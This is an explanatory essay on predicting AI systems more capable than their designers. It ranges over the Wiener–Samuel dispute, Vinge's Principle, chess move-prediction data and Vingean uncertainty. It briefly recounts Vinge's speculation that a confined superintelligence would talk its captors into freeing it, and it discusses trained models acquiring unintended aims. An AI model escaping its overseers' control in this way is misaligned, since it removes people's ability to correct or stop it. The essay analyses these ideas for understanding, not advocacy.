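# Predicting the behaviour of systems far more capable than their designers

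## What it means to predict a more capable system

People who build, test or regulate an artificial intelligence (AI) system want to know beforehand what it will do. With most machines this is possible because somebody understands the machine well enough to predict its behaviour. It is harder when the system is better at its task than anyone trying to predict it. The predictor may be the system's designer, an outside evaluator or a regulator, and may have help from other AI systems. The mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Arthur Samuel argued over this problem in 1960. In a 1965 essay, I. J. Good added that machines might one day design better machines, and the novelist Vernor Vinge later claimed that the arrival of such machines makes the future opaque.

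Much of the disagreement over whether a very capable system is "unpredictable" arises because people don't say which fact about the system they are trying to predict.

### Acts, results, aims and abilities

Suppose a baker hires a tax accountant because his accounts have become too complicated for him to follow. He will mostly fail to predict her specific actions, such as which deduction she will claim for the new oven, how many years she will spread the cost over, or whom she will call first at the tax office. If he could predict these reliably, he would hardly need her.

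He can still be fairly sure that the return will go in on time and that the bill will be lower than the one he would have arrived at alone. The developers of the chess computer Deep Blue and of AlphaZero, a program that plays Go, were in the same position. As Yampolskiy (2019) points out in *Unpredictability of AI*, they did not know which move their system would choose at each turn. They could predict only that it would try to win, and it did win.

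Her aims are a separate matter. She may be working towards the lowest legal tax bill, a record free of audits or her own fee, and any of these aims could lead to the same tax returns for years. A machine's aim, like an accountant's, is the result it steers towards, whether its designers wrote the aim in or the system picked it up in training. Calling this an aim does not imply that the machine has wishes or is conscious.

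Finally, the baker may ask about her abilities, meaning what she could do if she tried. He may ask whether she could handle an inheritance from abroad, or move money out of the business without his noticing. If she could move the money unnoticed, that is no evidence that she will, but it makes a mistake about her aims more dangerous.

The forecast of the result depends on the forecasts of aim and ability. If the baker is right that she wants his bill low and is good at her job, he can expect a low bill without knowing any of her steps. If he is wrong about either, he has no grounds for expecting a low bill, and he may be slow to find out because he cannot follow the steps. Chess was an easy case because the programmers had fixed the aim themselves. Yampolskiy concedes that in harder, real-world cases, designers may know the overall goal only in the abstract, or not precisely at all.

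Predictions also come in degrees. Yampolskiy defines unpredictability as the inability to predict a system's specific actions "precisely and consistently" even when its final goals are known, and he adds that this still allows statistical forecasts that beat chance. The baker may well know that his accountant claims for the delivery van four years out of five. Whether that is good enough depends on the consequences of a wrong prediction.

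### Capability and superintelligence

Capability is how well a system achieves a given aim in a given domain, whatever the aim is. An accountant who excels at cutting tax bills and one who excels at concealing theft may be equally capable. A system may have no single level of capability, because its capability can differ between domains. For example, a chess program can outplay every human and be unable to read a tax form.

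Arbital's *Advanced agent properties*, an entry in an online reference work on making AI systems do what people intend, compares such narrow systems to animals. A bee can make a hive and a beaver can make a dam, but neither can look at the other's work and figure out how to build a stronger dam with a honeycomb structure. The entry uses "general intelligence" to mean the ability to learn a wide variety of new domains, which humans have to a much greater degree than chimpanzees. It also points out that no machine can be superhuman at tic-tac-toe, because a person can already play it perfectly. A system can be far more capable than people only at tasks where people fall well short of the best achievable performance, which presumably include tax law, medicine, software and war.

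A superintelligence is a system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. Arbital's stricter definition requires better performance than any human on every cognitive problem. The looser definition suits the subject better, since a system could fail the strict test over some trivial puzzle and be no easier to predict. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) treats autonomy, or independence of action, as a property alongside generality and intelligence. Autonomy matters for prediction because a system that runs a firm's accounts unattended for a month has more behaviour to predict than an equally intelligent one that only answers questions.

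AI systems in December 2026 are far above people in some domains and unreliable in others. Programs have been superhuman at chess and Go for years, but the change in mathematics is recent. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) described how an unreleased Claude model attempted the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem dating from 1859. It failed, but improved a longstanding bound on a related question. In September an internal OpenAI model proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which mathematicians use to study the motion of fluids, are fatally flawed. This was the second of the seven Millennium Prize problems to be solved, as Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reported. In November a proof produced with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis. Anyone who judged AI's mathematical ability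 by the August failure was wrong within months, which suggests how quickly forecasts of ability can become outdated.

At the other end of the scale, Google researchers built *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) from questions that people typically solve in about a minute with pen and paper. Human raters answered 90.8% of the retained original questions correctly. The five best models scored 96% to 98% on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants of a question. Each rater answered a given question once, so the human figure is comparable to the models' single-try score. Most of the models' errors were in visual perception. A predictor therefore cannot infer from a prize-winning proof that a system will be reliable on a simple picture puzzle.

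One commenter on the Arbital page objected that its arguments shift between extremely powerful agents and an intermediate range of systems that are better than humans at some tasks and worse at others. Present systems are in that intermediate range. They are awkward to predict because neither "it will do what an expert would do" nor "it will do better than any expert" is true of every task.

### How designers make a model without choosing its aims

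At the core of a modern AI model, Aguirre explains, is a neural network, a mathematical structure containing billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called weights. People write the instructions in a conventional program, but the developers of a neural network choose a numerical score and let an automatic procedure adjust the weights repeatedly until the network's outputs score well. Aguirre suggests that "grown" describes this process better than "crafted".

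In rough outline, a language model in the first stage of training receives a stretch of text and outputs a probability for every possible next word or piece of a word. The training procedure then computes a penalty, the loss, which is large if the model gave a low probability to the piece that actually came next. It uses calculus to find which direction of small change in each weight would reduce the loss. It replaces each weight *w* with *w* − η·(∂*L*/∂*w*), where *L* is the loss and η is a small step size, and moves on to more text. In later stages the model writes whole answers or carries out tasks. People, other models or automatic checks grade the attempts, and the procedure shifts the weights so that highly graded behaviour becomes more likely.

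The developers know the data, the scoring rule and the update formula, but knowing these is not enough to know what the finished weights steer towards. Aguirre wrote in 2025 that people were not much better at understanding the inner workings of these networks than at discerning thoughts by looking inside a brain.

The baker could face the same difficulty if he paid his accountant a bonus for every year in which his tax bill fell. Even though he wrote the rule himself, after ten years he still couldn't tell from the payments whether she had come to care about his savings, the bonus, or producing returns that look good to a non-expert, because any of these would have earned her the same money.

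Misalignment is a mismatch between a system's aims or conduct and what its designers intended. Designers can cause it by choosing a score that fails to capture what they want. They can also choose a sensible score and still end up with a system whose aim only happened to match it on the training examples. Wording the objective more carefully helps with the first problem but may not help with the second.

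### Wiener, Samuel and the checkers program

The first dispute on the subject concerned a program that played checkers. Arthur Samuel wrote it for an IBM computer and described it in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959). The program looked a few moves ahead and scored each resulting position with a weighted sum of features such as the balance of pieces. It then worked backwards, assuming the opponent would always try to minimise the score, and picked the most favourable move. Samuel supplied the rules, a sense of direction and an incomplete list of features that might matter, and the program learned the weights from play. After 8 or 10 hours of machine time, it could play better than he could.

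Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, used this program as his main evidence against the popular belief that nothing can come out of a machine which has not been put into it. He reported that people who had played the checkers machine found it original in its tactics and even in the detailed weighting of its strategy. He granted that people may in principle be able to understand any machine's behaviour sooner or later, but warned that they might do so only long after the machine had finished its task, too late to prevent harm.

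Wiener also worried that people might give a machine the wrong aim. A bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity might bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learned that he should have stopped production six months earlier. If people cannot intervene once a machine has started, Wiener wrote, they had better be quite sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really desire and not "merely a colorful imitation of it".

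Samuel replied in the same journal, *Science*, that September. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* includes the line "A machine is not a genie, it does not work by magic." Samuel argued that a machine has no will and that, barring the occasional malfunction, nothing comes out of it that was not put in. He held that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or subsidiary ones it derives from those by rules the programmer specified. He thought that anyone who disagreed had to believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion.

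Samuel did not change his mind. Commenting in March 1981 on one of Wiener's older papers, he still called Wiener's later warnings an "almost paranoid obsession" and the fears largely unjustified (Samuel, 1981). Pessimists Archive's *The Original AI Doomer*, a newsletter article on the exchange, also concludes that Wiener's prophecies did not come true. That verdict fits his forecasts of social ruin better than the narrower claim Samuel was disputing. Samuel's comments do record one clear failure of prediction by Wiener, about what machines would be able to do. In the early 1950s, Wiener denied that machines would soon take dictation, translate between languages or do a librarian's work, and he took comfort in how much less complex computers were than the brain.

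Samuel was right about the aims of the machine he had built. He had fixed the sign of the term for the balance of pieces in the program's scoring sum. He noted that if he had reversed it, the program would have played "give-away" checkers, and learning would only have made it better at giving pieces away. Because the sign was fixed, the program could not learn to play to lose, even though it could discover ways to win that he had never considered.

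This defence does not carry over to present models, which are neural networks. In his paper, Samuel distinguished his own method, in which the experimenter designs a highly organised system to learn certain specific things, from what he called the neural-net approach, in which a randomly connected network acquires its behaviour through reward and punishment. He expected neural nets to lead to general-purpose learning machines and thought practical ones were a long way off, but they now exist. Samuel could read his program's aim off the code because the sign was part of the sum the program used to choose its moves. A neural network's training score is not part of the finished model, which contains only the weights that the score helped to select.

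Wiener's account of the machine's aim is also dated, though less so. He compared machines to the literal-minded magic of the sorcerer's apprentice and the monkey's paw. Current language models usually interpret a loosely worded request as intended, and one asked to maximise bottle production might well ask about sales. The harder problem now is finding out what aim a model acquired in training. Wiener's insistence on being sure of the purpose before starting the machine applies to that problem at least as well.

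Wiener had the better argument about the machine's acts. Even if its intentions derive from the programmer's rules, as Samuel said, it doesn't follow that the programmer knows what those rules will produce, any more than a person who writes down the axioms of arithmetic knows all the theorems. In *God and Golem, Inc.* (preface dated August 1963), Wiener accepted that in one sense Samuel had built in all of his checkers program's unexpected intelligence. But he argued that if Samuel had explicitly foreseen all of its new habits, he should have beaten it easily, and it beat him fairly consistently for a considerable period. Wiener added that Samuel was by his own account no checkers expert, and that he was able to beat the machine again after a little more instruction and practice. The gap in skill was small enough for one man to close by studying the game, but human players have made no such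 recovery against chess programs.

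## Why a stronger player's moves cannot be foreseen

Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* turns the gap between human players and chess programs into an argument about prediction. The principle, which takes its name from Vernor Vinge, is that in a domain too complicated for perfect play, a less intelligent agent cannot predict the exact moves of a more intelligent one. Arbital's example is Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the reigning world chess champion in 1997. Applied to an ordinary player, the argument runs as follows:

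1. If she could always predict Deep Blue's next move, she could make that move herself whenever it was her turn.
2. Anyone who always made the move Deep Blue would make would play as well as Deep Blue.
3. She does not play as well as Deep Blue.
4. Therefore she cannot always predict Deep Blue's next move.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so rejecting it means rejecting at least one of them. The argument does not depend on how Deep Blue works or how the player arrives at her predictions. If it is sound, it rules out predicting the moves by intuition, by studying old games or with a clever theory of computer chess.

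Yampolskiy extends the argument to superintelligence with a proof by contradiction. Suppose a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions. She could then make the same decisions, which would make her as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so no person could accurately predict its decisions.

This version covers every kind of decision instead of one game and makes the predictor weaker by definition, but it is less precise. "Smarter than any person" is an overall comparison, so the proof shows only that a person must fail to predict some of the system's decisions, not which ones or how many. A person could foresee every sum the system works out without matching its overall ability. The definition also compares the system with people working without computers. Chess is the better test case because ratings measure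 how much stronger one player is than another.

### Time, copies and other machines

In chess, anyone who knows the right move can make it, because moving a piece takes no skill. Some other acts require more than knowing what to do. A spectator may know which serve a tennis player is about to hit but be unable to hit it, and an economist may foresee an interest rate decision without having the power to set rates. The argument therefore applies to acts whose difficulty lies in working out what to do. Many of an AI system's acts are like this, since a person could type the same code or email if she knew what it should contain.

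A reader commenting on the Arbital page objected that a person could predict Deep Blue's move by doing all of its computations by hand. That is true in principle, but at one step per second, a billion steps would take her nearly 32 years, so she could not finish during the game. If the rules allowed her 32 years per move, she could play as well as Deep Blue, and the premise that she plays worse would be false. So the argument is about two players under given limits of time and equipment. An evaluator often has more time than the system had, perhaps a month to study a decision that took the system a second. Whether a month is enough depends on how much computation the system did in that second.

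Arbital limits the principle to prediction without machine aid. A player with a second Deep Blue can enter the same position and read off the move. This works if the program is deterministic, meaning the same input always produces the same output, or if the copy receives the same random numbers. Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, accepts that controlling deterministic systems is a much easier problem and solvable in theory.

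However, the copy also needs the same inputs. In chess the input is a board position, but a system that runs a firm's accounts for a month will respond to emails that nobody has written yet. The predictor can use the copy to see what the system would do in a situation she already has, but not to find out which situations will arise. Results such as Rice's theorem also rule out any general method for deciding how every program will behave.

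Another AI system can also help predict a system's behaviour, even if it is the weaker of the two. Engineers already use small language models to predict large ones, in a technique called speculative decoding. As *When Is a Draft Accepted?* (2026) describes it, a small, fast model drafts the next several tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The large model then checks them in parallel, keeps those before the first one it rejects, and often supplies a replacement at that point. Speculative decoding saves time only because the weaker model is right fairly often, and its mistakes do little harm because the large model corrects them. A regulator who relied on a weak model's forecasts would have no such correction until the system acted.

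When people have a helper, the relevant comparison is between the system and the whole team. In *Human and Computer Preferences at Chess*, Regan, Biswas and Zhou (2014) analysed "freestyle" tournaments, in which people consulted chess programs but had the final say over each move. They estimated playing strength on the Elo scale, where a player rated 100 points below an opponent can expect to score about 36%. They put the teams of 2007–08 at 3106 and the best programs of the time, playing alone, at 2985, although the gap shrank to 56 points when they excluded moves after move 60. By late 2013 programs playing alone had reached 3083, and the researchers concluded that the teams' advantage had not lasted.

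While the teams were stronger than the programs, Vinge's Principle gave no reason to think that they couldn't predict a program's moves. A sufficiently capable helper can therefore remove this obstacle to prediction for the team. But the person in the team then depends on forecasts that she may be unable to check, because the helper is also more capable than she is.

### Why the argument fails in noughts and crosses

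People can already play noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) perfectly, so the premise that the person plays worse than the machine is false. There are only 255,168 possible games, according to *255168 ways of playing tic tac toe*, and someone who looked at one per second would finish in three days. *Play Tic-Tac-Toe with Knuth* (2008) describes how the computer scientist Donald Knuth constructed nine true-or-false formulas that give the correct next move. The argument therefore does not rule out a person predicting a program's moves in this game.

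Even a perfect tic-tac-toe player might not be able to predict a perfect program's moves. Every opening square leads to a draw with best play, so the program may start in the centre, a corner or the middle of an edge, and she can't work out which from her own skill. She would have to look at the program, and Yampolskiy notes that people can verify a fixed program of this kind from its source code. Matching a system's skill removes the argument against predicting it, but the predictor may still need to know how the system chooses between equally good moves.

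Chess is the same kind of game on a much larger scale. In 1912 the mathematician Ernst Zermelo announced a theorem that covers both. AMS's *Looking ahead* explains that exactly one of three things is true of such a game: the first player can force a win, the second player can force a win, or either player can force a draw. So perfect play exists in chess too, but there are far too many possibilities for a person to find it by going through them.

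Whether a domain is complicated enough for Vinge's Principle depends on the predictor. *Rich domain*, an entry on the AI safety discussion site Alignment Forum, calls a domain "rich" relative to our own intelligence to the extent that it has too many irregular possibilities for us to search out all the best strategies, and its known rules don't let us easily prove that some event or goal is out of reach. By this standard, noughts and crosses may well be rich for a four-year-old.

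The entry lists domains in rough order of richness, from abstract noughts and crosses through chess and Go to the human brain, the internet and the real world. It places real-world noughts and crosses after abstract Go, presumably because a physical player can do things that the rules don't mention, such as distracting the opponent. Another entry, Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich*, makes a broad claim in its title, but its text is an unfinished draft.

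How well a more capable system's acts can be predicted depends on the size of the search. Medicine, law and software design surely involve searches large enough to make its acts unpredictable, but even such domains can contain simple tasks. If someone asks a superintelligence to add up a column of figures, anyone who can add can work out its answer beforehand, and the more reliable the system is, the safer the prediction.

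### How often predictions of single moves succeed

The Deep Blue argument rules out only perfect prediction. A player could foresee 95 moves out of 100 and miss the five that decided the game, and every premise would still hold. Only experiments can show how often people and programs predict correctly in practice, and most of the data comes from chess.

The best-known figures come from McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*. They took games from the website Lichess, sorted them by the players' ratings from 1100 to 1900, and left out the openings and moves made in time trouble. This gave roughly 500,000 positions in each rating band. Stockfish, then the computer chess champion, matched the human's move in 33% to 41% of positions. Leela, an open-source program built on the same design as AlphaZero, matched at most 46%. The researchers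 then trained networks called Maia to predict human moves instead of winning moves, and these matched between 46% and 53%.

In these tests the stronger player was predicting the weaker one, which is the reverse of the case Vinge's Principle describes. Even so, the tests show that being stronger is not enough to foresee someone's moves. Training on human games helped much more than strength did. Weakening Stockfish to a human level of play did not make it better at predicting weak players' moves.

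Later models have improved slowly. *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) reached an average of 53%. In *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026), Maia-3 reached 57.1% on a test set where the original Maia networks score 51.6%. A model that always gives one answer per position cannot score perfectly, because different people play different moves in the same position.

Some chess moves are much easier to predict than others. A model in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) predicted 87% of pawn promotions but only 56% of moves overall. Accuracy also varies with the player's skill. *Matilda* (2026) reports that the largest Maia-3 network predicted 52% of moves by players rated 900 to 1200, 61% by those rated 2500 to 2800, and 58% by those above 2800. Good players may be easier to predict because, when a position has only one good move, they find it more often.

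McIlroy-Young and colleagues measured how often weaker chess programs chose the same move as a stronger one. Their strongest version of Stockfish looked 15 half-moves ahead. Versions that looked ahead 1, 5, 9 and 11 half-moves agreed with it 45%, 47%, 63% and 69% of the time. Four weaker versions of Leela agreed with the strongest one 28%, 36%, 48% and 62% of the time. Each program was choosing its own best move, not trying to guess the other's, so a purpose-built predictor might do better.

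Yampolskiy suggests estimating surprise as proportional to the difference in intelligence. The chess figures support a link between the two, but not a proportional one, since looking five half-moves ahead instead of one made hardly any difference. The strongest Stockfish and the strongest Leela in the study agreed on only 47% of moves. The gap in strength can't fully explain this, because the stronger program matched the weaker one's moves no more often than the reverse. Many positions contain several good moves, and programs that work differently will often choose different ones. Part of a very capable system's unpredictability is therefore unrelated to its greater ability.

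Regan and colleagues used a statistical model to project how often a human player rated 2500, the level of a typical grandmaster, would choose the move a strong chess program ranks first. The projections ranged from 48% to 55%, depending on which games the positions came from. The rate is higher in positions where only one move avoids a quick defeat, because any competent player will find that move.

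In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), four top grandmasters, including Vladimir Kramnik and Dommaraju Gukesh, tried to find AlphaZero's moves in positions chosen to illustrate ideas that had been extracted from it and that human games seemed to lack. They found the move in 0%, 33%, 25% and 38% of the puzzles. After studying AlphaZero's analysis, they scored 42%, 58%, 42% and 44% on new puzzles about the same ideas. The size of the improvement is uncertain, because each player saw only 36 to 48 puzzles altogether and the puzzles varied in difficulty. An improvement is compatible with Vinge's Principle, because players who learn to find AlphaZero's moves are also becoming better at chess.

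The most direct way to test whether a machine can help predict a stronger program's moves is to train a network to imitate that program. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained networks on 15 billion Stockfish evaluations of the legal moves in positions from 10 million games. In their smaller-scale experiments, a network with 9 million weights picked Stockfish's best move in up to 63% of positions. A fully trained network of that size had a rating of 2025, against 2711 for the version of Stockfish that supplied its training data. Under the Elo formula, a player rated 686 points lower can expect to score about 2% of the available points. So a network can match a stronger program's choice in roughly three out of five positions and still lose almost every game to it because of its moves in the other positions.

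This kind of success also depends on familiar conditions. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a similar network that matched Stockfish's first choice in 56% of ordinary positions, but in only 2% of positions on strange boards with up to 15 white knights. It matched 23% of the time on starting positions with the back-row pieces shuffled, though its choice there was among Stockfish's top ten 89% of the time. Many opening moves are about equally good, so most of those misses were probably harmless.

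### From single moves to whole plans

A plan has many steps, and the chance of foreseeing all of them is much lower than the chance of foreseeing one. *Factorization-Guided Training and Inference for Diffusion-Drafted Speculative Decoding* (2026) gives the general formula for runs of guesses by a draft model. The chance that the first *k* guesses are all right is

*S*(*k*) = *a*₁ × *a*₂ × … × *a*ₖ,

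where each *a*ⱼ is the chance that guess *j* is right, given that all the earlier ones were. Suppose that a predictor foresees each move with a probability of 50% and that her successes are independent. The chance of foreseeing ten moves in a row is then 0.5¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. She would need to be right about 93% of the time on each move to have an even chance of getting all ten. If a system takes a thousand steps, a predictor who is right 99% of the time on each one will foresee the whole sequence about once in 23,000 tries.

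Assuming independence probably makes these figures too pessimistic, because easy moves tend to occur in the same lines. Suppose half of all ten-move lines are forced, with each move 90% predictable, and the other half are obscure, with each move 10% predictable. The average is still 50% per move, but the predictor foresees a complete line about 17% of the time, almost always a forced one.

The network that Mészáros and colleagues trained shows some of this clustering. On chess puzzles, it matched Stockfish's first choice 70.5% of the time and got the entire solution right 58.8% of the time. The solutions averaged 3.7 moves. If the network's success on each move were independent of the others, it would get only about 28% of solutions entirely right, or roughly 50% if the 3.7 moves include the opponent's replies.

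To foresee ten moves from the start, a predictor usually has to foresee the replies as well. If she guesses each reply correctly half the time too, and all her guesses are again independent, her chance falls to about one in a million. She does much better if she sees each move before predicting the next, because an early mistake then doesn't spoil her later predictions.

### The version of the principle that survives

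Vinge's Principle holds in a qualified form. If a system outperforms a predictor in some domain, she cannot exactly foresee every choice it makes there with the time and tools she has. She may still predict many of its choices, and with more time or a good enough copy of the system, she may predict all of them.

The same reasoning also puts a lower limit on how much her mistakes matter. Let *V*ₛ be the average result that the system achieves, measured by its own aim, and let *V*ₚ be the best average result that she could achieve for that aim with her own resources. One thing she could do is make whatever choice she predicts the system would make. Call the result of that policy *V*꜀. It cannot be better than her best, so *V*꜀ ≤ *V*ₚ, and therefore

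*V*ₛ − *V*꜀ ≥ *V*ₛ − *V*ₚ.

If the predictor acted on her predictions, she would have to fall short of the system's performance by at least the whole gap in capability between them. She can be right about nine choices in ten, but if the system is far better than she is, the choices she gets wrong must account for much of its advantage.

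## Predicting the result without predicting the steps

Vernor Vinge came close to the view that someone who cannot foresee a system's moves can foresee nothing important about it. He first met the problem as a writer, when he tried something like a story about the first human with amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected it and told him that neither he nor anyone else could write it.

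In January 1983 Vinge turned this into a claim about history, in a short piece for the magazine *Omni*. *Singularity*, an entry in an online dictionary of science fiction, reproduces the passage. Vinge wrote that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own and that "the world will pass far beyond our understanding". He added that writers who set a story more than a century ahead now needed a nuclear war in between, to slow progress enough that the world would still be intelligible.

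Vinge (1993) argued in *The Coming Technological Singularity* that humans can solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does because they can try out possibilities in their heads. Machines that ran such trials faster still would, he thought, bring a change as great as the one from the lower animals to humans. He expected them to differ from humans in more than speed, since a dog's mind running very fast for a thousand years would probably not reach any human insight. At that point, he wrote, "our models must be discarded", and he said science fiction writers already faced "an opaque wall across the future".

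In the same essay, however, Vinge confidently predicted that nobody could keep such a machine locked up. He asked readers to imagine being confined by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. He had little doubt that the captives would, within a few years of their own time, come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set them free. He predicted this result without saying what the advice would be, which ought to be impossible if the wall is really opaque.

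### The replies to Vinge

In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people to criticise the idea. Hanson's *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* records that thirteen sent comments, Vinge answered them, and a two-week public discussion followed.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom thought that superintelligence could arrive, and progress could then become extremely fast, without making the future impossible to predict. He also pointed out that complete unpredictability is a strong claim, because if people could know nothing about how their present choices would affect a world with superintelligence, they would have no reason to prefer one way of building it to another.

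Bostrom expected a superintelligence to spread through space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, and competing agents to behave in some of the ways that economics predicts. His most ambitious suggestion was to predict the future from a superintelligence's values. It would have great power to make the world fit those values, so someone who knew them could predict roughly where the world would end up, even if she couldn't work out which physical arrangement would satisfy them best. Bostrom assumed that, barring a serious mistake, the machine would have its creators' values. That assumption looks weaker now that developers train neural networks whose aims they cannot determine by inspecting the weights.

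The physicist Michael Nielsen asked what "unpredictable" means. Nobody was certain who would win the 1996 American presidential election, but the evidence strongly favoured Clinton over Dole, so the result was not unpredictable in any useful sense. Nielsen thought people could at least rule out some futures. Sending signals faster than light is almost certainly physically impossible, for example, and computer scientists have proved that some problems have no efficient solution, even on a quantum computer. These limits apply to a superintelligence too. Nielsen conceded that they are not the most interesting facts about the future, and he was unsure how much anyone could say about its politics or economy. Ruling out what a system cannot achieve also leaves a great many possible results.

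In his answer, Vinge softened his position to the claim that superhuman intelligence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than past ones, though he said his intuition still favoured the stronger version. He also recalled suggesting that any goal humans can state and objectively measure might be attainable after the singularity. He granted that Nielsen had found counterexamples, but the suggestion is itself a sweeping prediction about results. In *Singularity*, a message to the discussion that September, Hanson (1998) wrote that he was mostly satisfied that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable", and moved on to the question of how soon and how fast.

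The mathematician Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, quotes Vinge's 1983 passage as the true origin of current warnings about extinction. He doubts that machines will sustain the self-improvement Vinge had in mind, but that is a separate question from whether people could predict anything about machines that did.

### The drive to the airport

Eliezer Yudkowsky, another of the thirteen commenters, later explained how a prediction like Vinge's jailbreak can be reasonable. In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), he imagines a friend driving him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. Like the baker with his accountant, Yudkowsky can't predict each turn but is confident they will reach the airport. He would be just as confident if the friend lived in another part of the city and took different roads.

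His other example is a game between Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, and an ordinary grandmaster called Mr G. A weak player trying to predict either man's next move can only guess the best move in the position, so she would make the same guess for both. Her belief that Kasparov is better doesn't help her predict any single move, but it does change her forecast of the result, and a draw or a win for Mr G would count against that belief.

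One reader of the essay replied that there is nothing strange about this. Someone who sets a thermostat to 20°C can predict the temperature of the room but not when the heating will come on, because that depends on the weather and how many people are in the room. The thermostat switches the heating on or off according to how far the room is from the target, so different circumstances produce different actions but the same result. The comparison shows that this kind of prediction doesn't require the system to be intelligent. However, the thermostat's owner could predict every switch if she had the temperature readings, whereas she could see the whole board in one of Kasparov's games and still not know what he would do.

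### RandomBlue

Vingean uncertainty means being unsure which actions a capable agent will take but confident of their result. This is coherent even when the actions fully determine the result, as the moves do in a chess game. A thought experiment about an imaginary machine called RandomBlue shows why.

Suppose an ordinary player faces Deep Blue and, before each of its moves, writes down a probability for every legal move. A second machine, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random, using the probabilities she would give for Deep Blue in the same position. If she gives a knight move 30%, RandomBlue plays it 30% of the time. Her forecast of the next move is therefore the same for both machines, but she expects to lose to Deep Blue and to beat RandomBlue.

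White has 20 legal first moves, and a player with no idea what Deep Blue will do could give each of them a 5% chance. If she kept giving every legal move an equal chance, RandomBlue, which picks its moves using her probabilities, would play completely at random, and almost anyone could beat it. She would still expect Deep Blue to beat her easily. Yampolskiy's paper on unpredictability opens with a line from Yudkowsky that draws the same contrast, between the creative unpredictability of intelligence and the "noisy unpredictability of a random number generator".

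The arithmetic is consistent. If *m*₁, *m*₂ and so on are the possible next moves, the machine's chance of winning is

*P*(win) = Σ *P*(*m*ᵢ) × *P*(win | *m*ᵢ),

where *P*(win | *m*ᵢ) is its chance of winning once it has played *m*ᵢ. The two machines share the values of *P*(*m*ᵢ), but they differ in *P*(win | *m*ᵢ), because the same move means something different depending on why the machine played it.

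Suppose the machine could sacrifice its queen. As far as the player can calculate, the sacrifice loses, but she can't follow every line, so she leaves a 5% chance that it wins by force. She thinks that Deep Blue would play it 90% of the time if it wins and 1% of the time if it doesn't. Her probability that Deep Blue will play it is

0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0545,

and RandomBlue, by design, also plays it 5.45% of the time. If she then sees Deep Blue make the sacrifice, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on evidence, raises her probability that it wins to 0.045/0.0545, or about 83%. If RandomBlue makes it, her probability stays at 5%, because the lottery used only her own beliefs and contains no new information about the position. The same surprising move is bad news for her from Deep Blue and good news from RandomBlue.

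All this depends on her being unable to work out every consequence of the rules. The web page *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, which makes the argument with the current chess program Stockfish 17, describes a stronger player as one who knows more of those consequences. When such a player makes a surprising move, the weaker one learns something about chess. If she could calculate everything, including how Deep Blue's program would run, she would assign 100% probability to the move it makes. RandomBlue would then play exactly like Deep Blue, and she would expect the same result against both.

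Real predictors fall between these extremes. In Yudkowsky's earlier version of the story, Kasparov was the strong player, and one reader suggested letting Kasparov supply the probabilities for his own moves. A player that picked moves at random using those probabilities would be very strong, though it would presumably still make occasional mistakes. Ruoss and colleagues trained a network to imitate Stockfish that is close to a real RandomBlue, and it would lose almost every game to Stockfish.

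The comparison with RandomBlue also answers an objection about pinball. A reader of *Belief in Intelligence* pointed out that nobody can calculate a pinball's path off the bumpers, but everyone knows it will end up in the hole at the bottom, and asked whether gravity was therefore a genius. Another reader replied that the probabilities of the individual bounces are enough to work out where the ball ends up. A "random pinball" that drew each bounce from the observer's probabilities would therefore fall into the hole as well. The probabilities of Kasparov's individual moves are not enough to predict that he will win, because the observer also has to know that he is trying to win.

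### How much confidence, and on what grounds

Chess ratings put a number on the forecast of the result. If one player is rated *D* points above another, the Elo formula gives the stronger player's expected score as

*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400)),

with a win counting as 1 and a draw as one half. Each 400 points multiplies the odds by ten. For a gap of 800 points, *E* = 1/(1 + 0.01), or about 0.99, which could mean 99 wins and a loss in 100 games, or 98 wins and two draws. No move or position appears in the formula, so someone who doesn't know how the knight moves can use it.

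The formula works because much is already known about chess players. As with the baker's accountant, the predictor has to be right about the agent's aim and its competence. That competence must hold in the domain where the agent will act. In Yudkowsky's example, the friend must know the city, because an excellent and willing driver who has just moved there may not reach the airport on time.

*Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?* extends the chess argument to AI systems acting in the real world. It argues that the smarter they are, the easier it is to predict that they will reach "whatever destination they were steering toward". This is very little help in predicting what will happen if the aim is unknown. Working out a trained system's aim, mainly from its past behaviour, is a separate problem. Competence is also easier to establish in chess, where a program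 can play thousands of games under fixed rules. Nobody has a comparable record of AI systems running a country's electricity grid or fighting a war.

### A superhuman Go program that loses to a weak player

KataGo, an open-source program for the board game Go, seems to meet all these conditions. Its developers trained it to win, the rules are fixed, and it is far stronger than any human professional. By the reasoning so far, predicting that KataGo will win should be about as safe as a forecast can be.

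In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a second network, the adversary, to beat KataGo. The adversary started with random weights and learned by playing many games against frozen copies of KataGo, beginning with early, weaker versions. It could not see KataGo's weights, but it could give KataGo's network any position, see the probable reply, and use that prediction to look ahead. In effect, the researchers gave a weak player a good predictor of a strong player's moves.

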